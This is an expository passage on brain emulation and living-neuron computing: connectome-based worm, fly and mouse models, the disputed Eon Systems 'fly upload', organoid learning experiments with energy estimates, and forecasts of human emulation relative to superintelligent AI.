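The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In OpenWorm, signals went only from the neurons to the body, but in BAAIWorm the virtual worm's movements also change what it senses. The model has 136 detailed neurons and a soft body with 96 muscles, and the worm crawls in a realistic zigzag toward a chemical that attracts it.

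Zhao's team checked five of the model neurons against electrode recordings. They used an optimization program to set the synapses' properties so that the whole network's activity resembled recordings, without strictly requiring each synapse to match the transmitter the real cell releases. The model could therefore produce the right activity from the wrong synapses, which would make it a simulation of the worm rather than an emulation. It also leaves out more than half of the neurons and does not reproduce the worm's ability to learn which smells go with food.

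### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent and breathes through its skin for its first two weeks, so researchers can hold it still in gel, awake and without drugs, and watch most of its brain at once under a microscope. They use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when the cell is active. These recordings reach about 80 percent of the brain, the closest anyone has come to the 90 percent that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole-brain" recording.

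But calcium signals are slow, and most recordings of them capture 1 to 30 images a second, too few to show individual spikes. A newer method images voltage directly and has recorded tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons at close to the speed of spikes, though only for short periods.

Several groups have scanned whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses. By September 2025, software had traced the neurons and people were correcting the results, at a total cost of about $100 per neuron, compared with about $16,500 for the original worm map. The first models based on this wiring each cover a single circuit. One predicts how neurons in the brainstem hold the eyes in position. Other models have a virtual body and swim along with a moving scene, as real larvae do.

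The larva could become the first animal with a spiking brain for which researchers have both the wiring and the activity of most neurons in the same individual. That would let them test directly how well structure predicts behavior. But the larva's brain is still growing, and the adult's has about 10 million neurons.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, an international group of laboratories, published the wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, they kept it as simple as they could. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold and the same time constants. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

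$$w_{ij} = c \, s_j \, n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them and $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether software predicts that neuron $j$ excites or inhibits. The constant $c$ is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu's team set it by trial and error.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they activated touch neurons in the antennae, the neurons that command grooming fired. They then confirmed in living flies that the neurons predicted to drive feeding do so. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot in a fly, whose circuits vary little between individuals. But the responses tested were short and mostly inborn, and the model has no hunger, hormones or learning.

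Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system by building a network with the real connections between 64 types of cell, then training the unknown settings until the network could detect motion. Its predictions matched recordings from living flies across dozens of experiments. Because they used a repeated template of the wiring and trained the rest, the network models a typical fly's vision rather than a particular fly's.

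### The Eon Systems "upload"

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across a sandpit toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Beside it, points of light flicker in the shape of a fly's brain. The accompanying announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, described the fly's behaviors as driven by the emulated brain's own circuits. A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

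Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) came out on March 10 and explained the system. Shiu, now at the company, and his colleagues had joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the model.
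2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used a handful, including two types for steering and one for forward speed, and manually set how strongly each would affect the body. The controllers that move the legs came from earlier work, in which researchers trained them to imitate walking flies. Eon compared this approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modeling the engine.

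In this post, Eon called the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. The company also acknowledged that the model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It cautioned against taking the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behavior.

Many neuroscientists still considered the word "upload" wrong. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a contributor to a newer map of the fly's nervous system, publicly called the claim misleading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a walking command into movements of the six legs. Eon's model had none of these neurons. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same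 video.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking routines can hide errors in the brain model, because the routines turn almost any signal into a plausible step. The foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation research, also argues that unless the model carries one individual's memories, it is a generic model and not an upload.

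Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem two weeks after the announcement. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that a random network joined to the body using Eon's method might also produce a walking fly.

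That comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect the parts, while Eon's account describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. But in both systems, training outside the connectome produced the walking, so the walking can't be evidence that the connectome is right. Eon did show that Shiu's model can choose among a few behaviors while a body feeds it new input. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

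Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. But on that view, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body, and so was nearly every other model that uses a real brain's wiring.

### Fly models with a nerve cord

Two maps now include the part missing from Eon's fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole central nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,691 neurons. Imaging it took seven electron microscopes 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. *Cell* published the final version of the paper in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male connectome the largest brain map to date. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers a female with about 156,000 reconstructed neurons.

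"Complete" here means that the map includes nearly every neuron. Many synapses still haven't been matched to a neuron on one side or the other. Both sides belong to proofread neurons in 40 percent of the male's connections, and to identified cells in only 18 percent of the female's. The map will usually still show a link between two neurons that share many synapses, but the synapse count that a model uses as the link's strength may be inaccurate.

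The maps prompted a wave of stunts in September 2026 in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games. Mineault examined the ones with published code and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a later and more careful study, describes how researchers ran the maps in a virtual body without training them. The smell circuit at first responded too broadly, so they had to scale the output of one class of neuron to bring it into the range measured in flies. They also added a learning rule, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the fly's memory center. After training, the virtual fly turned away from an odor. This goes beyond Eon's demonstration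 because the model changes with experience, but the rule covers only one kind of synapse and one kind of learning, and it didn't come from the wiring map.

*The cyborg fly* (2026) kept the connectome fixed and replaced the virtual fly's muscles with other actuators, such as motors, to test how much the wiring contributes to movement. Reflexes still worked, but coordinated behavior needed extra control components, which the connectome could switch on but couldn't replace. So even with the nerve cord included, current models don't reproduce a fly's full movement from its wiring alone.

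### Mice and humans

The largest finished sample of a mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the sample unusually valuable. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

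Modelers have gone further than mapmakers by estimating connections that haven't been mapped. According to the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, scientists have modeled a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. In 2025 researchers in Japan and the United States used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so they estimated most connections from data on cell types and on the links between regions. Such a model can show how mouse cortex behaves in general, but it can't contain anything a particular mouse learned.

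The gap is wider for humans. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex containing about 16,000 neurons, and had fully proofread 104 of them by 2025. The Fudan University simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring can't have been a real person's because no one knows how all the neurons in a human brain connect. Zanichelli and colleagues treat such simulations as feasibility tests. The simulations show that computers can handle a network of that size, and would show the same if the connections were random.

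### Models trained on brain activity

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Over five years, the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe what they experienced. The team will train an AI model to predict their brain activity.

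*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes digital twins as working from the top down, mainly from recorded activity and behavior. Detailed biological models work from the bottom up, starting with structure and the properties of cells. Digital twins are therefore simulations rather than emulations.

The recordings are also too coarse to reveal the wiring. Stanford will use a powerful magnetic resonance scanner that measures blood flow and oxygen at a scale of about a millimeter, and magnetic sensors that follow activity by the millisecond. Going by the mapped human sample, a cubic millimeter of cortex contains thousands of neurons, so a measurement at that scale blends their activity. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording, as well as behavior, could reach a finer resolution than either and rival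 recordings from inside the brain. This is a hypothesis, and many different brains could produce the same blurred signals. It will be hard to test in people because electrodes reach so few of their neurons.

Digital twins have already had some success. SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* reports that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained one on more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching action films, and could then adapt it to another mouse with little extra data. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. These models may be very useful for planning experiments or studying disease, but they are steps toward copying a person only if researchers can also show that their internal parts correspond to real neurons.

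### What would count as a validated emulation

There is no agreed test for brain emulation. A reasonable one would check whether a model predicts activity that wasn't in the data used to build it, responds correctly when someone interferes with it, and behaves and learns as the animal does.

Predicting new activity is the easiest test to measure and the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons, because a digital twin could score well without being an emulation. Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without any information about the worms' wiring. The networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, and the team estimated that predicting roughly two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Testers should also compare a model's errors with how much the animal's own activity varies between trials.

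Interventions are a more revealing test. Silencing a neuron in the model should have the same effects throughout the network as silencing that neuron in a living worm. A model trained only on patterns of activity will often get these effects wrong, because its training data didn't include what happens when a neuron fails. Randi's measurements already allow thousands of such comparisons for the worm. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm turns inputs into outputs by systematically disturbing them, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

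To test behavior, Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers in a virtual world can't tell it from a living one. The Eon episode shows why this isn't enough by itself. In The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested repeating the test with a randomly wired network as a control. If the random network does as well, the body or the training explains the result. Carboncopies Foundation would also check the model's internal workings, for instance whether its internal compass works like a fly's and whether its responses change in different states.

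Learning is the hardest test of an emulation, and the most important one for anyone who wants to copy a person. Researchers could teach one fly to avoid a certain odor and another fly to avoid a different one, then scan both brains. Modelers would build an emulation from each scan without knowing which fly had learned which odor. Each emulation should avoid the odor its fly had learned to avoid, and should also learn a new odor about as fast as a living fly does. Nobody has yet done this with any animal.

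## Could computers made of living neurons become generally intelligent?

Nothing in physics prevents a computer made of living neurons from becoming generally intelligent, since human brains are made of living neurons, but no tissue in a dish has come close. The best results of 2026 include finding food on a grid of 36 squares and telling a handwritten 0 from a 1. The approach still deserves attention because living neurons already follow the update rules that emulation researchers have yet to work out.

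### How a dish of neurons does a task

Researchers usually grow neurons from stem cells, which they can make by reprogramming ordinary cells from an adult. For a flat culture, they spread separate neurons over a plate of electrodes, where the cells connect to each other. For an organoid, they let the stem cells multiply into a small ball, which develops several types of cell and some of the layering of an early brain. Most experiments use flat cultures, in which every cell is close to the electrodes and to the fluid that feeds it.

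Either kind of tissue does a task by exchanging signals with a computer in a loop. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write one pass through the loop as

$$y_t = d\big(b_t(e(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, such as the position of a ball in a game. The encoder $e$ converts it into electrical pulses, $b_t$ is the tissue's response, and the decoder $d$ converts the resulting spikes into an action $y_t$. Software then sends more pulses as feedback, typically regular ones after a success and irregular ones after a failure.

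It isn't obvious why regular pulses should work as a reward. Many researchers explain it with the free energy principle, a theory that neurons organize themselves to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should drift toward whatever behavior brings regular pulses.

If $e$ and $d$ stay fixed, any improvement has to come from a change in $b$, which means the tissue has changed. In many experiments some of the software also learns, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the neurons.

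### The 2023 program

Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues made the best-known case for the approach in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), which proposed scaling up organoids and connecting them to sensors, machines and each other. Their first argument was that brains use far less energy than computers. They estimated that a human brain does about as many operations a second as Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2022, but uses 20 watts where Frontier uses 21 million.

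They also argued that brains learn from less data. People can learn to tell whether two things are the same from about ten examples, while machines in 2018 still failed after ten million. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, trained on 160,000 games. A person would have to play five hours a day for more than 175 years to play that many.

Both arguments describe whole brains in living people. Someone who masters a new task after ten examples has already spent years learning about the world with a brain that evolved to do so, and a culture of neurons has had neither advantage. After training on enormous amounts of text, language models can now also learn many tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Learning from little data may therefore depend more on preparation than on what the learner is made of.

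### Pong and pole-balancing

Laboratories were connecting neurons to machines long before this. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Dresden University of Technology, traces the idea to 2000, when researchers connected neurons from a lamprey, a primitive fish, to a mobile robot. Later groups used cultured neurons to control a simulated aircraft and move pens across paper.

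The field became famous in 2022, when Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured human neurons to the game Pong. Pulses signaled the state of the game to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) says the neurons adapted within minutes. In National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, Lena Smirnova says the experiment proved that neurons in a dish can learn from feedback in real time.

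Improvement at Pong doesn't prove that neurons learned the game, because a hydrogel, a water-filled jelly with no cells, has since improved at it too. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite that result in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* as a reason for careful controls. Simple physical memory in the material or the apparatus could raise the score, so experimenters have to rule it out before they credit the neurons.

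Robbins's team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave mouse organoids the task of balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart. They sent the pole's angle to two neurons as pulses and used the activity of two others to push the cart. An episode ended when the pole tipped more than 16 degrees. Whenever average performance over the last five episodes fell below the average over the last twenty, a reinforcement-learning program chose a pair of neurons to stimulate, favoring pairs whose earlier stimulation had preceded improvements.

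With this coaching, the organoids won, by the team's standard, 46 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent under random stimulation, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2024, which covered 16 organoids, the rates were 22.8 percent with coaching, 4.4 percent with random stimulation and 2.3 percent with none.

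The random condition is a good control because a change that any stimulation could cause would have appeared there too. The match was imperfect, though, since the random condition stimulated five neurons at a time and the coach stimulated two. The coach was also a learning program, so part of the success may have come from it finding pulses that briefly put the tissue into a useful state. After 45 minutes of rest, the organoids' performance had returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, suspects that lasting improvement will require organoids with several brain regions.

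### Finding food on a grid

Zhou and colleagues, who work at the Australian company Cortical Labs and at Honda's European research institute, kept the encoder and decoder fixed. Their virtual agent searches for food on a 6 × 6 grid and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its one sensor has three possible readings, which indicate that a smell is strongest ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind. Software sends the reading as a pulse rate to electrodes in the middle of a flat culture and counts spikes in three surrounding regions, one for each action. The region most active relative to its usual level determines the move.

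Since nobody knew which pulses would work, the team tried 1,296 combinations of six settings, such as the current and the pulse rate. This took 26 cultures and more than 4,000 hours. They tested 64 of the combinations further, and 12 consistently did better than the controls.

The input electrodes are equally far from all three output regions, so the layout doesn't favor the right answer. Guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time. With the best 1 percent of settings, the cultures chose the correct action 39 percent of the time in the first episode and 53 percent in the fifth. Dishes with fluid but no cells stayed at about 10 percent. These results are much better evidence of learning than a Pong score.

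But the cultures didn't learn much. They were still at 39 percent in the fourth episode, so the whole gain came in the last one. Most of that gain came from moving forward at better moments. For the best 10 percent of settings, the rise was only from 35 to 42 percent.

The team also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns by trial and error from rewards. With both limited to 150 steps, the cultures scored 18 percent higher than the network in a single episode, and 25 percent higher in five episodes of 30 steps with rests between them. The team had tuned the network too, testing about 9,500 configurations.

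Comparing performance by the number of steps favors the cultures, because deep Q-networks typically need a lot of practice. This one needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up, or about 600 steps. A computer can simulate those almost instantly, while a culture takes 6 to 12 seconds per step, including feedback, at the settings that worked. With 1,000 episodes, the deep Q-network reached about three quarters of the maximum score. The cultures were still improving when the experiment ended, so their limit is unknown.

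A deep Q-network is also an odd choice for this task. With three readings and three actions, a learner could store everything it needs in a table of nine numbers, and a rule such as "turn toward the smell, otherwise go forward" would probably work from the first step. The team excluded tables and rules because they wanted to compare two kinds of network that learn. That is reasonable, but the comparison can't show that living neurons are a good way to solve the problem.

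It is also unclear whether the cultures started each trial from scratch. They rested for only two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes, and the team acknowledges that effects of earlier trials may have carried over. The experiment does support the claim that cultures can adapt to a very simple task in about half an hour, and in fewer steps than one small artificial network.

### Recognizing letters and digits

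Other experiments use the tissue as a filter in front of ordinary software. In this method, called reservoir computing, an input disturbs a complicated system and a simple program learns to read the answer from the disturbance, so the system itself doesn't have to learn.

In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) slid a robot's touch sensor across Braille letters and converted the contact into pulses for human organoids about half a millimeter wide. A separate program then used the organoids' spike counts to identify which of the 26 letters the sensor had touched. It got 61 percent right with one organoid and 83 percent with three, when guessing would give less than 4 percent. The experiment shows that the organoids' responses preserve information about the letters, but it doesn't test whether organoids can learn, because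 they received no feedback.

In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) did add feedback. They shrank images of handwritten 0s and 1s to 16 pixels, one for each input electrode, and trained a decoder on a single culture's responses. Then they froze the decoder and gave the culture rewarding or punishing pulses after each answer, for 1,000 images over about three hours.

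The best of their 55 sessions with that type of pulse reached 95.6 percent accuracy, only 3.7 points above the 91.9 percent the decoder had already reached without feedback. With every other type of pulse they tried, accuracy fell once feedback began. A useful further control would be to give the decoder the 16 pixels directly, because 0 and 1 are among the easiest digits to tell apart.

When the team moved to four digits, accuracy dropped to 50.6 percent. Guessing also gets harder with four, so a fairer comparison is how much information each answer carries. If the $K$ digits are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, an accuracy of $p$ gives

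$$I = \log_2 K + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{K-1}\ \text{bits,}$$

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That works out to 0.74 bits with two digits and 0.22 bits with four. The harder task therefore got less information out of the same culture, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to move on to more complex tasks.

### Scale and power

Schottlender and Volkova's team used a CL1, a commercial unit from Cortical Labs. They report that it holds about 800,000 neurons on 64 electrodes, 60 of which are usable. Sources disagree about the number of neurons in each unit, and the power that a brain-sized collection of units would need depends on that number. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found that each typically drew 22.7 watts.

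| Neurons per unit | Source of the figure | Units for 86 billion neurons | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Zhou and colleagues, for the cultures they made | 430,000 | 9.8 megawatts |
| 800,000 | Schottlender and colleagues, for their digit experiment | 107,500 | 2.4 megawatts |
| 8 million | Schottlender and colleagues, in their survey | 10,750 | 0.24 megawatts |

Using the middle figure, matching the brain's neuron count would take more than 100,000 units and about 120,000 times the brain's power. Together the units would use a ninth as much power as Frontier, whereas the brain uses about a millionth. Even this smaller advantage assumes that 100,000 separate dishes could do the work of a brain.

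Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023) reached a similar result from different data in *To brain or not to brain organoids*. They estimated that keeping one organoid alive takes about 30 millionths of a watt, five times as much as the same weight of brain tissue uses. Adding the electronics raises the total to about a megawatt per kilogram, or 1.4 megawatts for tissue that weighs as much as a human brain.

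Neither estimate includes all the energy used. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) argue in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* that any claimed saving must account for the energy needed to maintain the culture, record from it, stimulate it and run the digital controls. For the tasks that cultures can do today, ordinary chips already use less energy. Zhou and colleagues compare their system's 22.7 watts with the roughly 600 watts of a workstation with a graphics processor, but the program it competed against had a single hidden layer of eight units, which a cheap microcontroller could run on a fraction of a watt.

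The overhead per neuron could fall, because most of the power goes to pumps, heating and electronics, and a unit with ten times as many neurons wouldn't need ten times as much power for them. The energy argument therefore depends on growing much more tissue per unit.

Bigger tissue would make the shortage of electrodes worse. A CL1 has one usable electrode for every 13,000 neurons. In a brain, each neuron averages about 2,000 synapses, and many fibers run to distant regions. If developers linked 100,000 CL1 units, each culture could send signals to the others only through its 60 electrodes. Denser arrays exist, and the Santa Cruz team can pick out single neurons with theirs, but the team still used only four neurons to carry the pole's angle in and the cart's movements out.

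### Growing and keeping the tissue

Organoids normally have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surface, so the cells at the center of a large organoid die. Thomas Hartung, the senior author of the 2023 program, said that organoids would have to grow from about 50,000 cells to 10 million, according to Science in Public's *Real AI will need biology*. UC Santa Cruz now says its organoids contain up to several million neurons, so that goal may be within reach, but a mouse has 70 million neurons. To grow larger organoids, engineers are developing systems of tiny channels to do the job of blood vessels, which Hartung and others describe in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*.

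A larger organoid would still lack the layout of a brain. Researchers usually steer an organoid to become one kind of tissue, such as cortex, so it has no other regions to exchange signals with. Such an organoid also lacks the dopamine circuits that animals use to learn from reward. Researchers can fuse organoids of two regions, but a human brain has many regions, with specific long-range connections between them.

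Two organoids grown the same way can also behave quite differently. Magliaro and Ahluwalia call organoids noisy, with little or no reproducibility, and say nobody can yet predict from one organoid how a whole brain's worth would behave. Even a single culture changes over time. In later sessions of the Dresden digit experiment, activity became concentrated in one part of the dish and accuracy fell. Published results probably make the field look more reliable than it is because, according to the Dresden survey, researchers rarely report failed or unstable experiments.

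Zhou and colleagues grew their neurons for about 90 days before using them. According to the survey, a CL1 culture lives for up to six months. Organoids at FinalSpark, which supplied the Braille experiment, last two to twelve weeks. A child needs years of experience to become generally intelligent, so today's tissue would die long before it finished a comparable education, even if it could retain what it learned.

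When a culture dies, what it has learned is lost, because nobody can read out the strengths of its synapses and write them into another culture. Some kinds of transfer may be possible. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) proposes a "knowledge transplant" for reservoir computing, and Zhou and colleagues found that their best settings also worked on cultures they hadn't used to find them. But a new culture given those settings still has to learn the task for itself.

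### The argument from the human brain

Supporters can reply that human brains already show that living neurons can produce general intelligence. Each brain grows from a single cell without an engineer specifying its synapses, and organoids already go through some of the early steps on their own. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who wasn't involved in the pole-balancing study, concludes from it that the capacity to adapt is built into cortical tissue itself. If he is right, the remaining tasks are to give the tissue a blood supply, more regions, better connections and long enough training, none of which requires a theory of intelligence or a scan of anyone's brain.

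The argument establishes that neurons can support general intelligence. But the human examples all grew inside bodies, with senses, hormones and years of contact with other people, and nobody knows how much of this is necessary. Neurons alone may not be enough, just as a pile of transistors isn't a computer. As developers restore more of the missing conditions, the argument applies better, but they also come closer to growing a human brain. The result would take years to educate, with none of the speed or copying that makes machine intelligence powerful. Hartung said in 2023 that a system as smart as a mouse could be decades away, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Efficient and powerful biological computing harnesses brain organoids* (2023).

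Living tissue is more likely to be used as one part of a larger machine. Barros and colleagues imagine a robot in which cultured neurons process fast-changing signals from touch and motion, while conventional AI keeps the map, plans the route and prevents collisions. They treat the idea that such a combination could do anything its parts can't as an untested hypothesis. If such a hybrid became generally intelligent, it would probably be mostly because of the AI.

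### Could the tissue feel anything?

Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" in the title of their Pong paper to mean roughly that the cells respond to input and adapt. The word ordinarily means the ability to feel, which would give the people who grow the tissue moral obligations to it. Smirnova and colleagues caution that words like "sentience" and "consciousness" can't be applied directly to simple cell cultures, and Magliaro and Ahluwalia wrote in 2023 that nobody had detected either in an organoid.

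It isn't clear how anyone would detect feelings in a culture of neurons. An injured animal cries out or protects the wound, but a culture's only output is spikes at a few electrodes, which software turns into whatever action the experimenter has chosen. Improvement at a task isn't a sign of feeling if a hydrogel can improve at Pong. The pulses that the Dresden team calls punishment follow wrong answers, but there is no evidence that they hurt.

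The best reason to think that today's tissue feels nothing is that it lacks so much of what a living brain has. Hengen describes the Santa Cruz organoids as having no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain and no goals. But anyone who wanted more capable tissue would probably try to add those things, along with more brain regions and a longer life. Each addition would weaken the case that nobody is being harmed. A developer who reached human-level intelligence this way would own something with much the same claim to moral concern as a person, and might be running thousands of such systems.

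*Intersection between the biological and digital* lists consciousness, moral status and governance among the questions that organoid research raises, and Smirnova's program would involve ethicists and the public from the start. Haussler says his team aims to study the brain and treat disease, not to replace computers with brain tissue, which he thinks would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human cells. Using mouse cells avoids some of those issues, though mice can also suffer.

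## Could a human emulation arrive before superintelligent AI?

A human emulation will probably not arrive before superintelligent AI. Forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2120s, while most forecasts for AGI fall between about 2030 and 2050, and superintelligence could follow AGI within a few years. But the dates for emulation are little more than informed guesses, and some changes in funding, science or policy could bring the arrival of emulation and superintelligence much closer together.

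### Sandberg's model

The most familiar date for human emulation is 2064. Many web pages credit it to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but it comes from a later working paper, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg ran his 100,000 times, and each run had the same steps:

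1. Choose a level of detail, centered on electrophysiology (level 5 of the 2008 list) and usually within about one level of it. This determines the computing power $C$ that an emulation needs.
2. Choose a budget $B$ for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Choose a path for $M(t)$, the computing power that a dollar buys in year $t$. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of past data, so improvement slows and eventually stops. The hardware is ready in the first year when $M(t)\,B \ge C$.
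4. Choose a year within the next three decades when large-scale research begins.
5. Choose how long scanning takes from then, typically about ten years, roughly as long as it took to sequence the human genome.
6. Choose how long neuroscientists take to learn to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three parts is ready:

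$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Of the runs that ended in an emulation, a quarter produced one before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Sandberg put the chance of an emulation before 2040 at 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

The median of 2064 excludes the 20 percent of runs in which computing never became cheap enough. If those count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 percent, and it doesn't reach half until the early 2070s. When Sandberg ran the model on older computing data, the median was earlier, 2059, but 51 percent of the runs failed. The model can therefore give an early median along with a high chance that emulation never arrives.

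Sandberg warned readers not to take the dates too seriously, because the inputs were mostly his own guesses. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle, and its results can't test that assumption.

### What has changed since 2014

On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that the model's price of computing nears a floor by about 2040 and never falls below it. In many runs, it would therefore never become cheaper to emulate a brain on a computer than to grow one in a womb. Hanson found this very implausible, since biological brains seem far from optimized. He added that if the money available for a project never grows, economic growth must have stopped too.

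In a later version of the paper, Sandberg called the floor a pessimistic assumption and added a calculation without it. Many of the failed runs would succeed without the floor, but the median might not come much earlier because many of those runs would succeed late.

The dispute matters less now because the hardware exists, at least for the level of detail that Sandberg considered most likely. One emulation at that level would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, and AI companies already own far more. Removing hardware from Sandberg's model brings its median arrival date forward to the mid-2050s, according to a rough recalculation from his spreads.

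The delay in starting large-scale research, however, pushes the estimate later. Sandberg's model allowed this research to begin at any time from 2014 to 2044, and nobody has yet begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain. The American program that Schons describes aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If the human effort starts between 2027 and 2044, the model's median returns to about 2060 even with the hardware constraint removed, close to where it was twelve years ago.

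The model's biggest omission is the cost of scanning, since its budget covers only computing. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost $100 billion, a hundred times the model's largest budget.

A human emulation may also arrive with less warning than it would if hardware were still the obstacle. Sandberg expected that, with hardware as the obstacle, people would see emulations of small animals well before anyone could afford to run a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience can come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress.

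### Newer forecasts for emulation

Schons offers a more detailed schedule, based on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. An accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive between 2029 and 2034 with an investment of about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

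Schons calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the date could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for a human, which extends the human range to the late 2090s. The human budget also looks low beside the $100 billion for a connectome alone at today's equipment prices, so scanning would have to become much cheaper by the 2040s. The schedule also covers only a generic human brain.

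Estimates in this field can change fast. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report gave an estimate of up to 17 years for a mouse connectome. Schons thought emulation was absurd when that report came out, but now believes a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million.

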